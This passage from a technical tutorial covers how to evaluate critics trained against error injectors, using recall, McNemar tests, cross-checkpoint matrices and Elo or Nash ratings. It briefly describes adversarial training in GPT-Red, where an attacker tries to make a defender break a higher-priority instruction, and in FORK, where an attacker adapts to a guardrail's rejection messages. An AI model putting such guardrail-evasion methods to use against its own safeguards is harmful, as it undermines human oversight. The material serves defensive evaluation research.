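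On DeltaBench, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5% over two rounds, but the share of wrong steps the critic caught fell by 11.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of wrong and correct steps, 1,542 in total, so the critic missed about 86 more of the 771 wrong steps than it had before the first round.

Part of this is a shift towards leniency. One way to estimate how much is to assume that a critic's flag rates on wrong and correct steps stay a fixed distance apart on the logit scale, whatever its threshold. Under that assumption, the original critic would have caught about 41% of wrong steps if it had only become lenient enough to clear 68.2% of correct ones. The trained critic caught 52.8%, so it also became better at telling them apart. Leniency can help when a critic guides a solver's search, because a false alarm makes the solver rewrite a good step. But someone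 relying on the critic to catch errors in long solutions would be better off with the untrained version, which caught more of them.

Comparing critics at the same false-alarm rate avoids this trade-off. Each critic needs to output a confidence score, and its threshold should be set on the development set to give that rate. Pahwa and colleagues report 53.0% recall on unfamiliar applications at a 10% false-alarm rate.

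### The transfer gap

The transfer gap measures how much better a critic is at its training material than at natural errors:

*G* = recall on inserted errors − recall on natural errors

Recall on natural errors and recall on inserted errors both need fixed test sets. If the inserted errors come from the current injector, the gap between the two recalls will shrink whenever the injector improves, even if the critic stays the same. A held-out sample of insertions from several rounds avoids this.

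Suppose a critic starts with the results in the first row of this table. The other rows are four invented outcomes of further training.

| Outcome | Inserted errors caught | Natural errors caught | Clean items cleared | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 60% | 85% | 10 |
| Improvement that transfers | 80% | 70% | 85% | 10 |
| Overfitting to the injector | 85% | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Flagging more of everything | 85% | 78% | 60% | 7 |
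| Forgetting inserted errors | 60% | 60% | 85% | 0 |

The two smallest gaps belong to critics that got worse or just started flagging more readily, so a small gap is not a goal in itself. A critic that flags everything has a gap of zero. When a critic overfits to the injector, the gap widens because recall on inserted errors rises while recall on natural errors stays flat or falls, and accuracy on clean items holds steady.

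In BugLab, moving from a fixed set of random bugs to new ones widened the performance gap between random and real bugs from 42.4 to 48.2 points, and using the trained selector narrowed it to 45.4. These figures are approximate because the random-bug test contains some clean code.

In SPC's published results, the gap between recall on injected errors and recall on natural errors depends heavily on which natural errors are used. On errors from the round-1 injector, the original critic's recall was 67.5% and the round-1 critic's was 86.8%. Subtracting each critic's recall on wrong steps from PRM800K gives a gap of −6.7 points for the original critic and 0.7 for the round-1 critic. With DeltaBench instead, the gaps are 3.5 and 37.5 points.

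PRM800K was closer to the training data than DeltaBench was. The models' first examples and the problems used in the game came from PRM800K's training portion, and the game's solutions were short like PRM800K's, whereas DeltaBench's are long. But much of the jump on DeltaBench came from the critic flagging fewer steps of any kind in long solutions, since the share of correct steps it accepted there also rose by 22.5 points. The jump is therefore not purely overfitting. A single gap measured on one benchmark would have shown only part of this change.

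The initial gap between the critic's recall on inserted errors and on natural ones is hard to interpret, because one set may be easier. Changes in the gap can also mislead when one recall is near 100%. For example, if recall on both sets improves by 0.75 on the logit scale, it could rise from 90% to 95% on inserted errors and from 50% to 68% on natural ones. The gap then falls from 40 points to 27 even though the critic improved equally on both, so it helps to compute the gap on the logit scale as well.

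The code-review system offers the most direct evidence of transfer to natural flaws. Pahwa and colleagues' untrained model found 7 of the 172 VulnGym advisories. Supervised training raised that to 10, and play against injectors raised it to 18, or to 23 with a wider range of training applications. A finding counted only if the critic located both where an attacker gets in and where the damage happens. Even the best result covers only 13% of the advisories, and the scores do not penalise false alarms.

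### Comparing two checkpoints on the same items

When two critics judge the same items, the items on which both are right or both are wrong reveal nothing about which critic is better. Only the disagreements matter. If *b* is the number of items that the new critic gets right and the old one got wrong, and *c* is the number that changed the other way, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

This is McNemar's test. If the critics are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and *z* falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

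Suppose that, on a set of 400 items, the new critic gets 30 right that the old critic got wrong, and gets 10 wrong that the old critic got right. Its accuracy rises by 5 points, and *z* is 20/√40, or 3.2. Equally good critics would differ by this much only about once in 600 comparisons. The evidence looks much weaker if the two scores are treated as if they came from separate sets of items. At an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error of the difference would then be √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or 3.1 points, giving a *z* of about 1.6, which would occur by chance about one time in ten.

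The test should be run separately on flawed and clean items. If all 30 gains were on flawed items and all 10 losses were on clean ones, the critic may only have started flagging more items, even if the combined *z* is large.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but steps from the same solution are related. *Hard2Verify* has 1,860 steps but only 200 solutions to 80 problems, and one misunderstanding can change a critic's verdict on several steps. Recchia and colleagues handle this by resampling whole groups of related items instead of single items. The same method works for the difference between two critics.

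A significant result also applies only to the two checkpoints tested, and another training run with a different random seed might not repeat it. In the code-review system, scores for the same method had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across seeds. Pahwa and colleagues therefore compared methods within each seed, using at least twelve seeds for the smaller critic, which reduced the standard error of a difference to 0.4 to 0.6 points. Sampling adds noise when a critic gives different answers to the same prompt, so *LeanPRM* reports the mean and spread of three evaluation runs.

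### How rarity changes precision

Balanced test sets measure recall and false alarms efficiently, but they make a critic look far more precise than it will be in use. If a share *π* of items is flawed, and the critic has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, its precision is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Pahwa and colleagues' critic caught 84% of flaws and wrongly flagged 10% of clean changes in the application it was trained on. In a balanced test, where half the changes are flawed, 89% of its warnings would be correct. That share falls to 30.7% if 5% of changes are flawed, and to 7.8% if 1% are. At the 1% rate, a reviewer who ran the critic on 10,000 changes would get 84 correct warnings and 990 false ones.

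The figures are worse on unfamiliar applications, where recall is 53.0% at the same false-alarm rate. Precision would then be 21.8% if 5% of changes were flawed and 5.1% if 1% were.

Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does. When 1% of changes are flawed, a critic that caught every flaw but still flagged 10% of clean changes would have a precision of only 9.2%. For half of its warnings to be correct at 84% recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.85%.

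Measuring a rate that low takes many clean items. On 200 of them, a critic with a false-alarm rate of 0.85% would raise one or two false alarms on average, too few to distinguish it from a critic with twice that rate. Even zero false alarms on 300 clean items only rules out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A test can use a few hundred flawed items, but it needs several thousand clean ones if the critic is meant for material where flaws are rare. Clean items are easier to collect than natural errors, though some will contain flaws that nobody has noticed. If experts read every supposedly clean item that the critic flags, they can remove the ones with real flaws from the false-alarm count with little effort.

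## Playing every checkpoint against every other

A fixed set of natural errors measures the critic but not the injector, and it may contain few of the flaws that the critic learned to catch early in training. Matches between saved checkpoints measure both models and include those early flaws. A cross-checkpoint matrix is a table of evasion rates for every saved injector against every saved critic. If the rows are critics and the columns are injectors, both in training order, the diagonal shows matches between models from the same round. The other cells show matches that never took place during training, and they can reveal failures that leave the in-loop win rate unchanged.

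### Filling the table

1. Save both models at fixed intervals, including the versions from before the first round.
2. Give every saved injector the same source tasks, run the validity check on its output once, and store an equal number of valid insertions from each.
3. Run every saved critic on every stored set and on one shared set of clean items, with the same prompt and settings throughout.
4. Enter each evasion rate with its confidence interval, and put each critic's accuracy on clean items beside its row.

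The clean items show whether a critic with low evasion rates across its whole row has only become stricter.

All the critics in a column judge the same insertions, so McNemar's test from the previous section can compare any two of them, but it can't compare two injectors, whose insertions differ. A batch that happens to be easy lowers every value in its column, which makes the injector look weak. Comparing two stored batches from each injector shows how much the columns vary by chance.

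Label errors also distort whole columns, because neither early nor late critics flag harmless edits that pass the validity check. Each stored set therefore needs its own audit.

Stored sets of flaws are a fair test only if the injector writes them without first trying them out on the critic, as in SPC and the code-review system. An injector that does try them out will tailor them to that critic, so each injector checkpoint has to generate new flaws against each critic checkpoint.

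With 120 insertions per cell, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points at an evasion rate of 14% and 9 points at 38%. For rates near zero, the usual symmetric interval is a poor approximation, and the Wilson interval, which never extends below zero, works better. For 6 evasions in 120, the Wilson interval runs from 2.3% to 10.5%.

### Costs and shortcuts

Suppose there are ten checkpoints of each model, with 120 valid insertions per injector and 200 clean items. At a pass rate of 70%, the injectors need about 1,700 attempts to produce the 1,200 valid insertions, and the critics then give 14,000 verdicts. Writing new insertions for each of the 100 cells would take about 17,000 attempts.

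That saving matters most when the validity check is slow. In the code-review system, a training run took about eight hours, most of it spent building programs and running exploits. Pahwa and colleagues report that writing the changes, reviewing them and updating the models together took less than two hours of full GPU use. They store the result of every check, so several critics can review a change without the check being repeated.

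Doubling the number of checkpoints doubles the number of insertions but quadruples the number of verdicts on them. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon faced this problem with simulated creatures that competed for a cube over 500 generations. They used only the champions from every tenth generation, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100. They argue that this loses only short-term detail and makes the table easier to read.

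Checkpoints saved at regular intervals can miss a short cycle. If the strategies repeat every ten rounds and the researchers save a checkpoint every tenth round, every checkpoint comes from the same point in the cycle and the models seem not to change. Saving a few consecutive rounds as well avoids this.

Another way to save verdicts is to keep all the checkpoints but fill only some cells of the table. With 20 checkpoints of each model, the full table has 400 cells. The first and last rows and columns, plus every cell within three steps of the diagonal, total 190 cells. The outer cells show long-term change, and the cells near the diagonal show recent forgetting. A random sample of the remaining cells can pick up slower cycles.

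### Where the method comes from

Researchers who evolved simulated agents developed these tables in the 1990s. In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations, which fills half of the table. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano filled the whole table by also including opponents from later generations, and called this a Master Tournament.

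Nolfi and Floreano evolved a small predator robot with a camera against a prey robot that had no camera but could move twice as fast. If both sides had improved steadily, predators would have caught the prey of earlier generations and prey would have escaped earlier predators, so each side's wins would have filled one half of the table. Even in the best of ten runs, the two halves looked much the same. When Nolfi and Floreano watched the robots, they saw predators repeatedly lose and rediscover the same two kinds of strategy, even though each robot was tested during evolution against opponents from the previous ten generations.

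Watching the robots was necessary because the table alone is ambiguous. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and drew Cliff and Miller's triangle for each run. Players that cycled regularly produced diagonal stripes, while players with more complex strategies cycled irregularly and produced an uneven patchwork, which the paper calls tartan. But a patchwork also appeared when players reproduced at random, whether or not they won.

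Cartlidge and Bullock then classified 22 plots from published research. Ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular stripes. Real cycles may therefore rarely look like the textbook picture, so Cartlidge and Bullock advise examining the strategies as well as the plots.

### Progress, forgetting and narrow adaptation

The table shows evasion rates for three invented runs. All have 10% on the diagonal, so their in-loop win rates are identical.

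| Run | Critic | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 1 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| | 2 | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| | 3 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Forgetting | 1 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| | 2 | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| | 3 | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Adaptation only to the current opponent | 1 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| | 2 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| | 3 | 40% | 40% | 10% |

When the injector and critic both improve steadily, the rates rise from left to right because later injectors beat each critic more often, and they fall from top to bottom because later critics catch more of the flaws each injector inserts.

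In the forgetting run, the third critic misses 40% of the first injector's flaws, while the second critic missed only 4%. Miconi and Channon look for cases like this, where a model loses to an opponent that its ancestor could beat. If a critic has forgotten, the miss rate rises down a column. If an injector has forgotten, the miss rate falls from left to right along a row. A single such cell can be due to chance, so it is worth testing again with new insertions.

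In the run where each side adapts only to its current opponent, each critic learns to catch the current injector's flaws and does equally badly on all others, so the third critic is no better overall than the first. Matches against the first critic would still look encouraging, because the third injector evades it 40% of the time, up from 10% for the first injector. The problem shows up when the third critic plays the first injector and misses 40% of its flaws.

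### A cycle of three

The next run looks similar at first, with 10% on the diagonal and higher rates everywhere else.

| | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Critic 2 | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Critic 3 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each critic does well against its own injector, but the next injector evades it half the time. The third critic is weakest against the first injector, so the results form a cycle. All the averages are 30%, so any ranking based on them, including a rating computed from these results, would show the three critics as tied.

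These nine numbers show that the third critic has lost the ability to catch the first injector's flaws, but they do not prove that the run is cycling. A cycle also requires the injector to return to those flaws, and it could instead produce new ones. The fourth injector's results against the three existing critics help to distinguish these two cases.

| | Injector 4 returns to old flaws | Injector 4 finds new flaws |
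|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Critic 2 | 30% | 50% |
| Critic 3 | 50% | 50% |

Both versions of the fourth injector evade the third critic equally often, so the current match doesn't distinguish them. Matches against the first critic do, because it still catches the old flaws. A single return to those flaws could still be an isolated lapse. In a lasting cycle, the fifth and sixth rounds would resemble the second and third.

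The mix of flaws provides a separate check. Miconi and Channon treat creatures with similar columns as probably similar in form, but two different kinds of flaw can be equally hard for the same critics. If the fourth injector has returned to the first injector's flaws, their flaw mixes should be close to each other and far from those of the injectors in between. If the old mix returns but the first critic now misses 40% of the flaws instead of 10%, the injector has made progress, because it is making the same kinds of error more subtly.

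The order of events can help distinguish a cycle from random drift. In a cycle, the type of flaw the critic currently misses most should predict what the injector does next. In Cartlidge and Bullock's random runs, knowing one side's strategy didn't help predict the other's.

A cycle can also be shorter than this one. Nolfi and Floreano describe a case where each side has two strategies, and each of the predator's strategies beats one of the prey's and loses to the other. The earlier cycle between calculation errors and misread conditions is of this kind.

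### Row effects, column effects and the remainder

In larger tables, patterns are harder to see by eye. One way to summarise the table is to split each evasion rate into four parts:

*e*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *x*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the average of the whole table. The row effect *r*ᵢ is critic *i*'s average minus *m*, and the column effect *c*ⱼ is injector *j*'s average minus *m*. The remainder *x*ᵢⱼ is the part of the entry that the two models' overall strengths do not explain.

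In the three-by-three cycle, every row and column effect is zero. The remainder is −20 points on the diagonal, +20 points for each critic against the next injector, and zero for the first critic against the third injector. If the run continued, the same values would repeat on every third diagonal, producing Cliff and Miller's stripes.

Sampling noise can also produce a remainder. A cell with evasion rate *e* and *n* insertions has a sampling variance of *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*. The comparable figure for the remainder is the sum of its squared values divided by (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). With 120 insertions per cell, this figure for the cycle is about 39 times the average sampling variance, far more than noise could produce.

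Evasion rates near zero create a remainder even without noise. In the steady-progress run, the average evasion rate is 5% against the third critic, 5% for the first injector, and 14.4% across the whole table. Adding the effects gives a predicted rate of −4.4% for the first injector against the third critic. The real rate is 1%, which leaves a remainder of 5.4 points even though the rate depends only on the two models' overall strength. Across the whole table, the remainder is about 5 times the sampling variance.

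I built that run from the skill formula, so on the logit scale the remainder disappears apart from rounding.

On the logit scale, cells with very few evasions become extremely noisy, and a cell with none has no finite value. The researchers handle both problems with simulation. They fit the skill formula to the table, use it to generate a thousand artificial tables with the same number of insertions per cell, and count how many have a remainder at least as large as the real table's.

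### The matrix from the code-review system

Pahwa and colleagues published a cross-checkpoint matrix for their code-review system, with 120 valid changes per cell. The diagonal pairs models from the same period and shows the rate of about 14% reported earlier. The critics' effects have a range of 0.31, and the injectors' effects have a range of 0.33. Both ranges are far too large to be sampling noise, so most of the table reflects real differences in overall strength.

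The variation that the models' overall strengths don't explain has six times the variance expected from sampling. Pahwa and colleagues think this may reflect specialisation, meaning that some models do better or worse against particular opponents than their overall strength predicts. They did not test this statistically, because they fitted the effects to untransformed rates, and low rates alone can leave unexplained variation.

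The skill formula gives a rough idea of how much low rates could contribute to the remainder. With six checkpoints of each model, a diagonal of 14%, and skills that rise by 0.5 per checkpoint on both sides, the row and column effects each span 0.32, close to the published values. This table contains no specialisation, yet its remainder is about 3.4 times the sampling variance, and sampling noise would raise that to about 4.4. The real models may not have improved so evenly, but low rates could explain more than half of the published remainder.

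Pahwa and colleagues also considered counting "incomparable" pairs of critics, in which each critic does better than the other against at least one injector, as possible evidence of a cycle. They don't report the count as a result because it was no different from the count in shuffled data, which averaged 14.0 out of 15 pairs.

The count is so uninformative because noise alone can make two critics incomparable. The fifteen pairs come from six critics. If two critics are equally good and face six injectors, the chance that one of them comes out ahead all six times is 2/64, or about 3%, so noise alone would make about 97% of such pairs incomparable. A more useful count would include only pairs in which both differences are well outside the margin of error.

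### A nearly monotone matrix: GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues tested checkpoints from a smaller experiment run while developing GPT-Red. An attacker tried to make a defender model break an instruction that should have taken priority. During training, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist one strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. The success rate would also follow this pattern if the two models were cycling through the same strategies.

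The matches between checkpoints suggest progress instead. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" against all the defender checkpoints, including early ones. An attacker that was only returning to old strategies would not keep improving against every defender. This result concerns the attackers. The evidence that the defenders improved comes mainly from separate tests, in which their robustness rose fairly steadily.

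When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, the result was closer to adaptation to the current opponent. They say these attackers improved mainly against the defender they trained with and did worse against others, but they do not publish the numbers.

In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacker was looking for each defender's particular weaknesses instead of relying on one general attack. A table of those replays would have a large remainder, even though specialising in this way is a useful skill.

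### A mixed matrix: FORK

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail, a model that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions, against an attacker that reads every rejection message. Each side builds up a library of written advice while its model's weights stay fixed, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of that library.

The attacker adapts to the guardrail's messages, so Man and colleagues could not reuse stored attacks. They played each of four attacker checkpoints against each of five guardrail checkpoints on 65 training tasks, making up to five attempts per task. Filling the 20-cell table took up to 6,500 attempts.

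The four attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. The rate then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The guardrail therefore improved early and then levelled off, with no clear sign of later forgetting.

The attackers' side of the table is harder to interpret. Each new attacker did slightly better than the previous one against the guardrail in use at the time. Success rates rose from 35.9% to 37.5%, from 31.2% to 35.9%, and from 37.5% to 39.1%. One task is worth about 1.5 points, so the gains are one, three and one tasks. Even if the largest gain came from three tasks changing in the attacker's favour and none changing the other way, a difference that large would occur by chance one time in four.

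No attacker was best against every guardrail. The third attacker was strongest against the initial guardrail and its first two updates, the second attacker was strongest against the third update, and the fourth attacker was strongest against the last. Man and colleagues conclude that the attackers had complementary strengths. That may be right, but each cell has a margin of error of about 12 points, so attackers of equal strength could easily produce the same pattern.

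Man and colleagues also used the table to choose which guardrail to deploy. The version after the second update had the lowest average attack success and the lowest worst case, at 35.9%, so they chose it over the two later versions. Choosing a checkpoint by its scores makes those scores slightly optimistic, but they also tested it on tasks not used in training.

Man and colleagues also used a table of this kind during training to choose each side's opponents. They calculated the mix of saved attackers that would be hardest for the guardrails, and the mix of guardrails that would be hardest for the attackers. In the three-by-three cycle, the hardest mix uses each injector a third of the time and evades each critic 30% of the time. A critic trained on that mix cannot do well by remembering only the latest flaws.

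Training against only the latest opponent led to an attack success rate of 36.2% on new tasks, compared with 31.1% for the full method. The higher rate could mean that the guardrail forgets old attacks, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could also be chance.

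## What Elo-style ratings show and hide

A cross-checkpoint matrix for twenty injectors and twenty critics has 400 cells. A rating system replaces them with forty numbers, one for each checkpoint, and predicts the result of any match from the difference between two ratings. Most such systems descend from the one Arpad Elo devised for chess. Ratings make a long run easy to plot and can estimate the results of matches that nobody played. These estimates assume that skill is a single quantity, which is false when the results contain a cycle.

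### Converting evasion rates into rating points

If injector *i* has rating *I*ᵢ and critic *j* has rating *C*ⱼ, the probability that the injector evades the critic is

*e*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*C*ⱼ − *I*ᵢ)/400))

This is the earlier skill-difference formula in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 rating points. Solving for the critic's lead gives

*C*ⱼ − *I*ᵢ = 400 log₁₀((1 − *e*ᵢⱼ) / *e*ᵢⱼ)

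| Evasion rate | Critic's lead in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 38% | 85 |
| 25% | 191 |
| 14% | 315 |
| 10% | 382 |
| 5% | 512 |
| 1% | 798 |

An evasion rate of 14% puts the critic about 315 points ahead of the injector, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,315 or 3,000 and 3,315. Equal ratings mean that the injector evades the critic half the time, not that the two models are equally good at their jobs, since the jobs are different.

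### Computing the ratings

Elo's original method updates both ratings after every match. If *S* is 1 for an evasion and 0 for a catch, and *e* is the predicted evasion rate, the injector's rating rises by *K*(*S* − *e*) and the critic's falls by the same amount. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is gradient descent on the prediction error, and that a *K* of 16 or 32 gives Elo's own updates. An injector that is 315 points behind has a predicted evasion rate of 14%, so with *K* = 32 it gains 27.5 points when it evades the critic and loses 4.5 when it doesn't. If it evades 14% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average.

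Online updating suits models that are still changing, but the ratings keep fluctuating even when a model's strength is constant. When *K* is 32 and the opponents' ratings are fixed, these fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 53 points.

For saved checkpoints, it is better to fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the formula above and finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Balduzzi and colleagues prove for Elo ratings that each player's predicted total of wins then equals its actual total. The same condition holds for injectors and critics. On a full table with equal numbers of insertions in every cell, the ratings therefore rank the critics in the same order as their average evasion rates. The ratings add only a scale and a way to handle missing cells.

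Ratings can't be fitted if the models split into two groups that never play each other, because the results contain no information about how the groups compare. A model that never wins also has no finite rating. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) had to leave several agents out of a graph for this reason. A weak prior that pulls ratings towards the middle keeps them finite.

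The standard error of a lead estimated from one match is about 174/√(*ne*(1 − *e*)) points, where *n* is the number of insertions and *e* is the evasion rate. With 120 insertions, the 95% margin of error is 90 points at an evasion rate of 14% and 143 points at 5%. Some rating systems, such as Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, track uncertainty by storing a mean and a standard deviation for each player.

Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so the scale needs an anchor. The simplest choice is to fix the first critic's rating at 1,000. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced the game-playing system AlphaZero, rated training checkpoints together with an established program and fixed that program's rating at its published value.

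Even when one player's rating is fixed as an anchor, an agent's rating can still depend on which other agents are rated with it. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixed a baseline Go player's rating at 1,000, but in preliminary experiments the ratings of unchanged agents still varied a good deal when the other agents changed.

### A chain of matches always fits

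During training, each model usually plays only its immediate opponents. The first injector plays the first critic, the second injector plays the first critic and then the second, and so on. With three injectors and three critics, this gives a chain of five matches. Six ratings have five independent differences, so they can reproduce all five results perfectly, and this fit is no evidence that the ratings are meaningful.

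In the three-by-three cycle from the previous section, each new injector evades the current critic 50% of the time, and training the critic then cuts that rate to 10%. The 50% rate gives the new injector the same rating as the current critic, and the 10% rate puts the retrained critic 382 points above that injector. Both sides therefore appear to climb 382 points a round. The table compares these ratings with those calculated from all nine cells, with the first critic fixed at 1,000 in both cases.

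| Model | Rating from in-loop matches | Rating from the full table |
|---|---|---|
| Injector 1 | 618 | 853 |
| Injector 2 | 1,000 | 853 |
| Injector 3 | 1,382 | 853 |
| Critic 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critic 2 | 1,382 | 1,000 |
| Critic 3 | 1,763 | 1,000 |

With the full table, all three critics have equal ratings, and so do all three injectors. The in-loop ratings predict that the first injector would evade the third critic about once in 700 attempts, but it actually does so half the time. If the fourth injector returns to the first one's flaws, it evades the third critic 50% of the time and gets a rating of 1,763, although the first injector, an identical model, has a rating of 618.

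The cycling run's false climb is also steeper than the real climb in the previous section's steady-progress run, so anyone comparing the two by their rating curves would prefer the cycling run. In the steady-progress run, new injectors evaded the old critic 23% of the time, and the same calculation gives a climb of about 172 points a round.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if the true win rates don't fit the rating formula exactly, at least two match schedules will always give the same players different final ratings. The proof uses schedules in which exactly one path of matches connects any two players, such as a chain. Playing more games on the same schedule makes the ratings more precise but doesn't correct them.

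Even when skill is a single quantity, a chain of matches measures it poorly because errors add up along the chain. Eighteen matches separate the first and last of ten critics. If each match has 120 insertions and an evasion rate of 14%, the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is about 380 points.

Elo-style ratings can fail to fit the results only when the matches form a loop, and the shortest loop has two injectors and two critics. In the cycle, the second injector is 382 points stronger than the first based on results against the first critic, but 235 points weaker based on results against the second. No set of ratings can fit both differences, so a single match from outside the chain, between the first injector and the second critic, is enough to expose the misfit.

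### Rating image generators

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) applied ratings to a pair of models much like an injector and a critic. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. They saved 20 checkpoints of each from one training run on photographs of house numbers and played every generator against every discriminator. The Glicko-2 ratings rose over training in much the same way as a standard measure of image quality.

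They then left out all matches between checkpoints from distant points in training. The generators' average win rates stopped being informative, because late generators faced only strong discriminators, but the ratings still tracked the improvement. This is good evidence that ratings can reduce the number of matches needed when a run is making progress, though the result would be harder to trust if the full table had not already shown that progress. A band of matches around the table's diagonal contains loops, so it can reveal a short cycle, but a cycle much longer than the band's width can look like steady progress at every step.

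Ratings were most useful where no good outside measure existed. On hand-drawn pictures of apples, a quality score from a network trained on house numbers ranked the untrained generator best, but the ratings kept rising as the researchers judged the drawings to be getting better.

Their scoring also penalizes discriminators that reject everything. Each match includes a batch of real images, and every real image that the discriminator rejects counts as a win for the generator. Applying this to critics would replace the evasion rate with the average of the evasion and false-alarm rates. A critic that flags every item would then lose half its games, whereas its rating would be infinite if only evasions counted. However, an injector's rating would also rise when a critic flags clean items, which the injector had nothing to do with. Rating on evasions alone and listing each critic's accuracy on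 clean items beside its rating avoids this.

Olsson and colleagues report two other weaknesses that also apply to injectors and critics. Games are decided one image at a time, so a generator that makes only a few kinds of image can still score well. Likewise, an injector that has collapsed onto one hard flaw will have an excellent rating. In a toy problem where the generator became nearly perfect, later discriminators stopped giving useful judgments, even of earlier generators. The researchers got sensible ratings by adding discriminators that had each trained against ten past opponents.

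### Ratings that steer training

Pahwa and colleagues use Elo ratings to make decisions while training the code-review system. Every model starts at 1,200, *K* is 32, and models that share an assignment are normally rated within 120 points of each other. At the end, the researchers deploy the highest-rated critic from the checkpoint with the best validation score.

In the worked example, when two injectors are given the same assignment, the one with the lower reward loses rating points. This suggests that the ratings compare models in the same role, at the same time and on the same task. Such ratings are a sensible way to choose among four critics, but they can't show whether all four are improving.

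The ratings are also slow to adjust and noisy for this purpose. A model plays about 25 rated blocks between tournaments. If each block is a win or a loss against evenly matched opponents, the rating of a new model that is somewhat stronger than average will have moved only about two-thirds of the way to its true value by the next tournament. The random variation in that rating, about 50 points, is large compared with the 120-point window.

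Replacing models can raise the average rating even if no model improves. Suppose four critics have ratings of 1,260, 1,230, 1,190 and 1,120, which average 1,200. A tournament removes the lowest-rated critic, and its replacement enters at that average, as in Pahwa and colleagues' system. The new average is 1,220. If ordinary updates only move points between critics, 20 tournaments like this one would add 400 points to the average. *Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) gives each new model its parent's rating instead, which can add even more points when the parent is one of the strongest.

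*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) uses TrueSkill in a related game, where four "teachers" write programming problems and four "students" solve them. The system uses the ratings to favour pairings that should be evenly matched. Every ten steps, it also replaces the lowest-ranked quarter of each group, ranking each model by its mean rating minus a multiple of the rating's uncertainty.

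Ranking by that lower bound penalises models that have played few matches. If the bound is the mean minus three times the uncertainty, a model with a mean of 26 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 17, while a model with a mean of 24 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 21. The first model is probably better but is more likely to be dropped.

A teacher wins a match if the student solves fewer of its problems than expected, and the student wins if it solves more. If the expected number rises as all the students improve, the ratings will not show that improvement. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret the alternating lead between teachers and students as an arms race, but cycling would also produce it. Their better evidence, which doesn't depend on the ratings, is that the teachers' programs became more complex and the population did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.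 It averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for a single model that wrote and solved its own problems.

Both systems use ratings to choose who plays whom, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. Hamilton and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed schedule, and they cite earlier work in which ratings failed to converge when the schedule depended on those ratings.

### Duplicate opponents

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player's rating rises if the pool includes many copies of an opponent it beats. This can happen by accident when researchers save checkpoints at regular intervals and the injector hardly changes for a while.

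Suppose the pool for the three-by-three cycle contains four copies of the first injector instead of one. That injector evades the first critic 10% of the time and the third critic 50% of the time. The average evasion rates across the pool are now 20% against the first critic, 30% against the second and 40% against the third. The first critic's rating is now 170 points above the third's, although the two were tied before and neither critic has changed.

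Their remedy, Nash averaging, rates each critic by its average result against the hardest mix of injectors, and each injector against the hardest mix of critics. Man and colleagues used the same kind of mixes to choose training opponents. If several mixes are equally hard, Nash averaging uses the most even one. In the cycle, the four copies of the first injector split its weight of one third, so each gets one twelfth, and all the critics are tied again. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) calls this property invariance to clones.

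Nash averaging can also discard most of the table. In the steady-progress run, all the weight goes to the last injector and the last critic, since each is the best choice whatever the other side does. The critics' ratings are then their evasion rates against the last injector, which are 45%, 23% and 10%. These ratings summarize progress reasonably well, but they would not show whether the last critic had forgotten how to catch flaws from an early injector with no weight. Sampling noise can also change the weights when several models are about equally strong.

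The method applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A table of evasion rates for valid insertions meets that condition, but the full training game may not, because an injector can also lose reward by failing the validity check. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating that applies to more general games and is also unaffected by clones.

### Results that one number cannot describe

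Clones are a problem with the pool, but some results don't fit one rating per player, whatever the pool. In an example from Go given by Balduzzi and colleagues, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Ordinary Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

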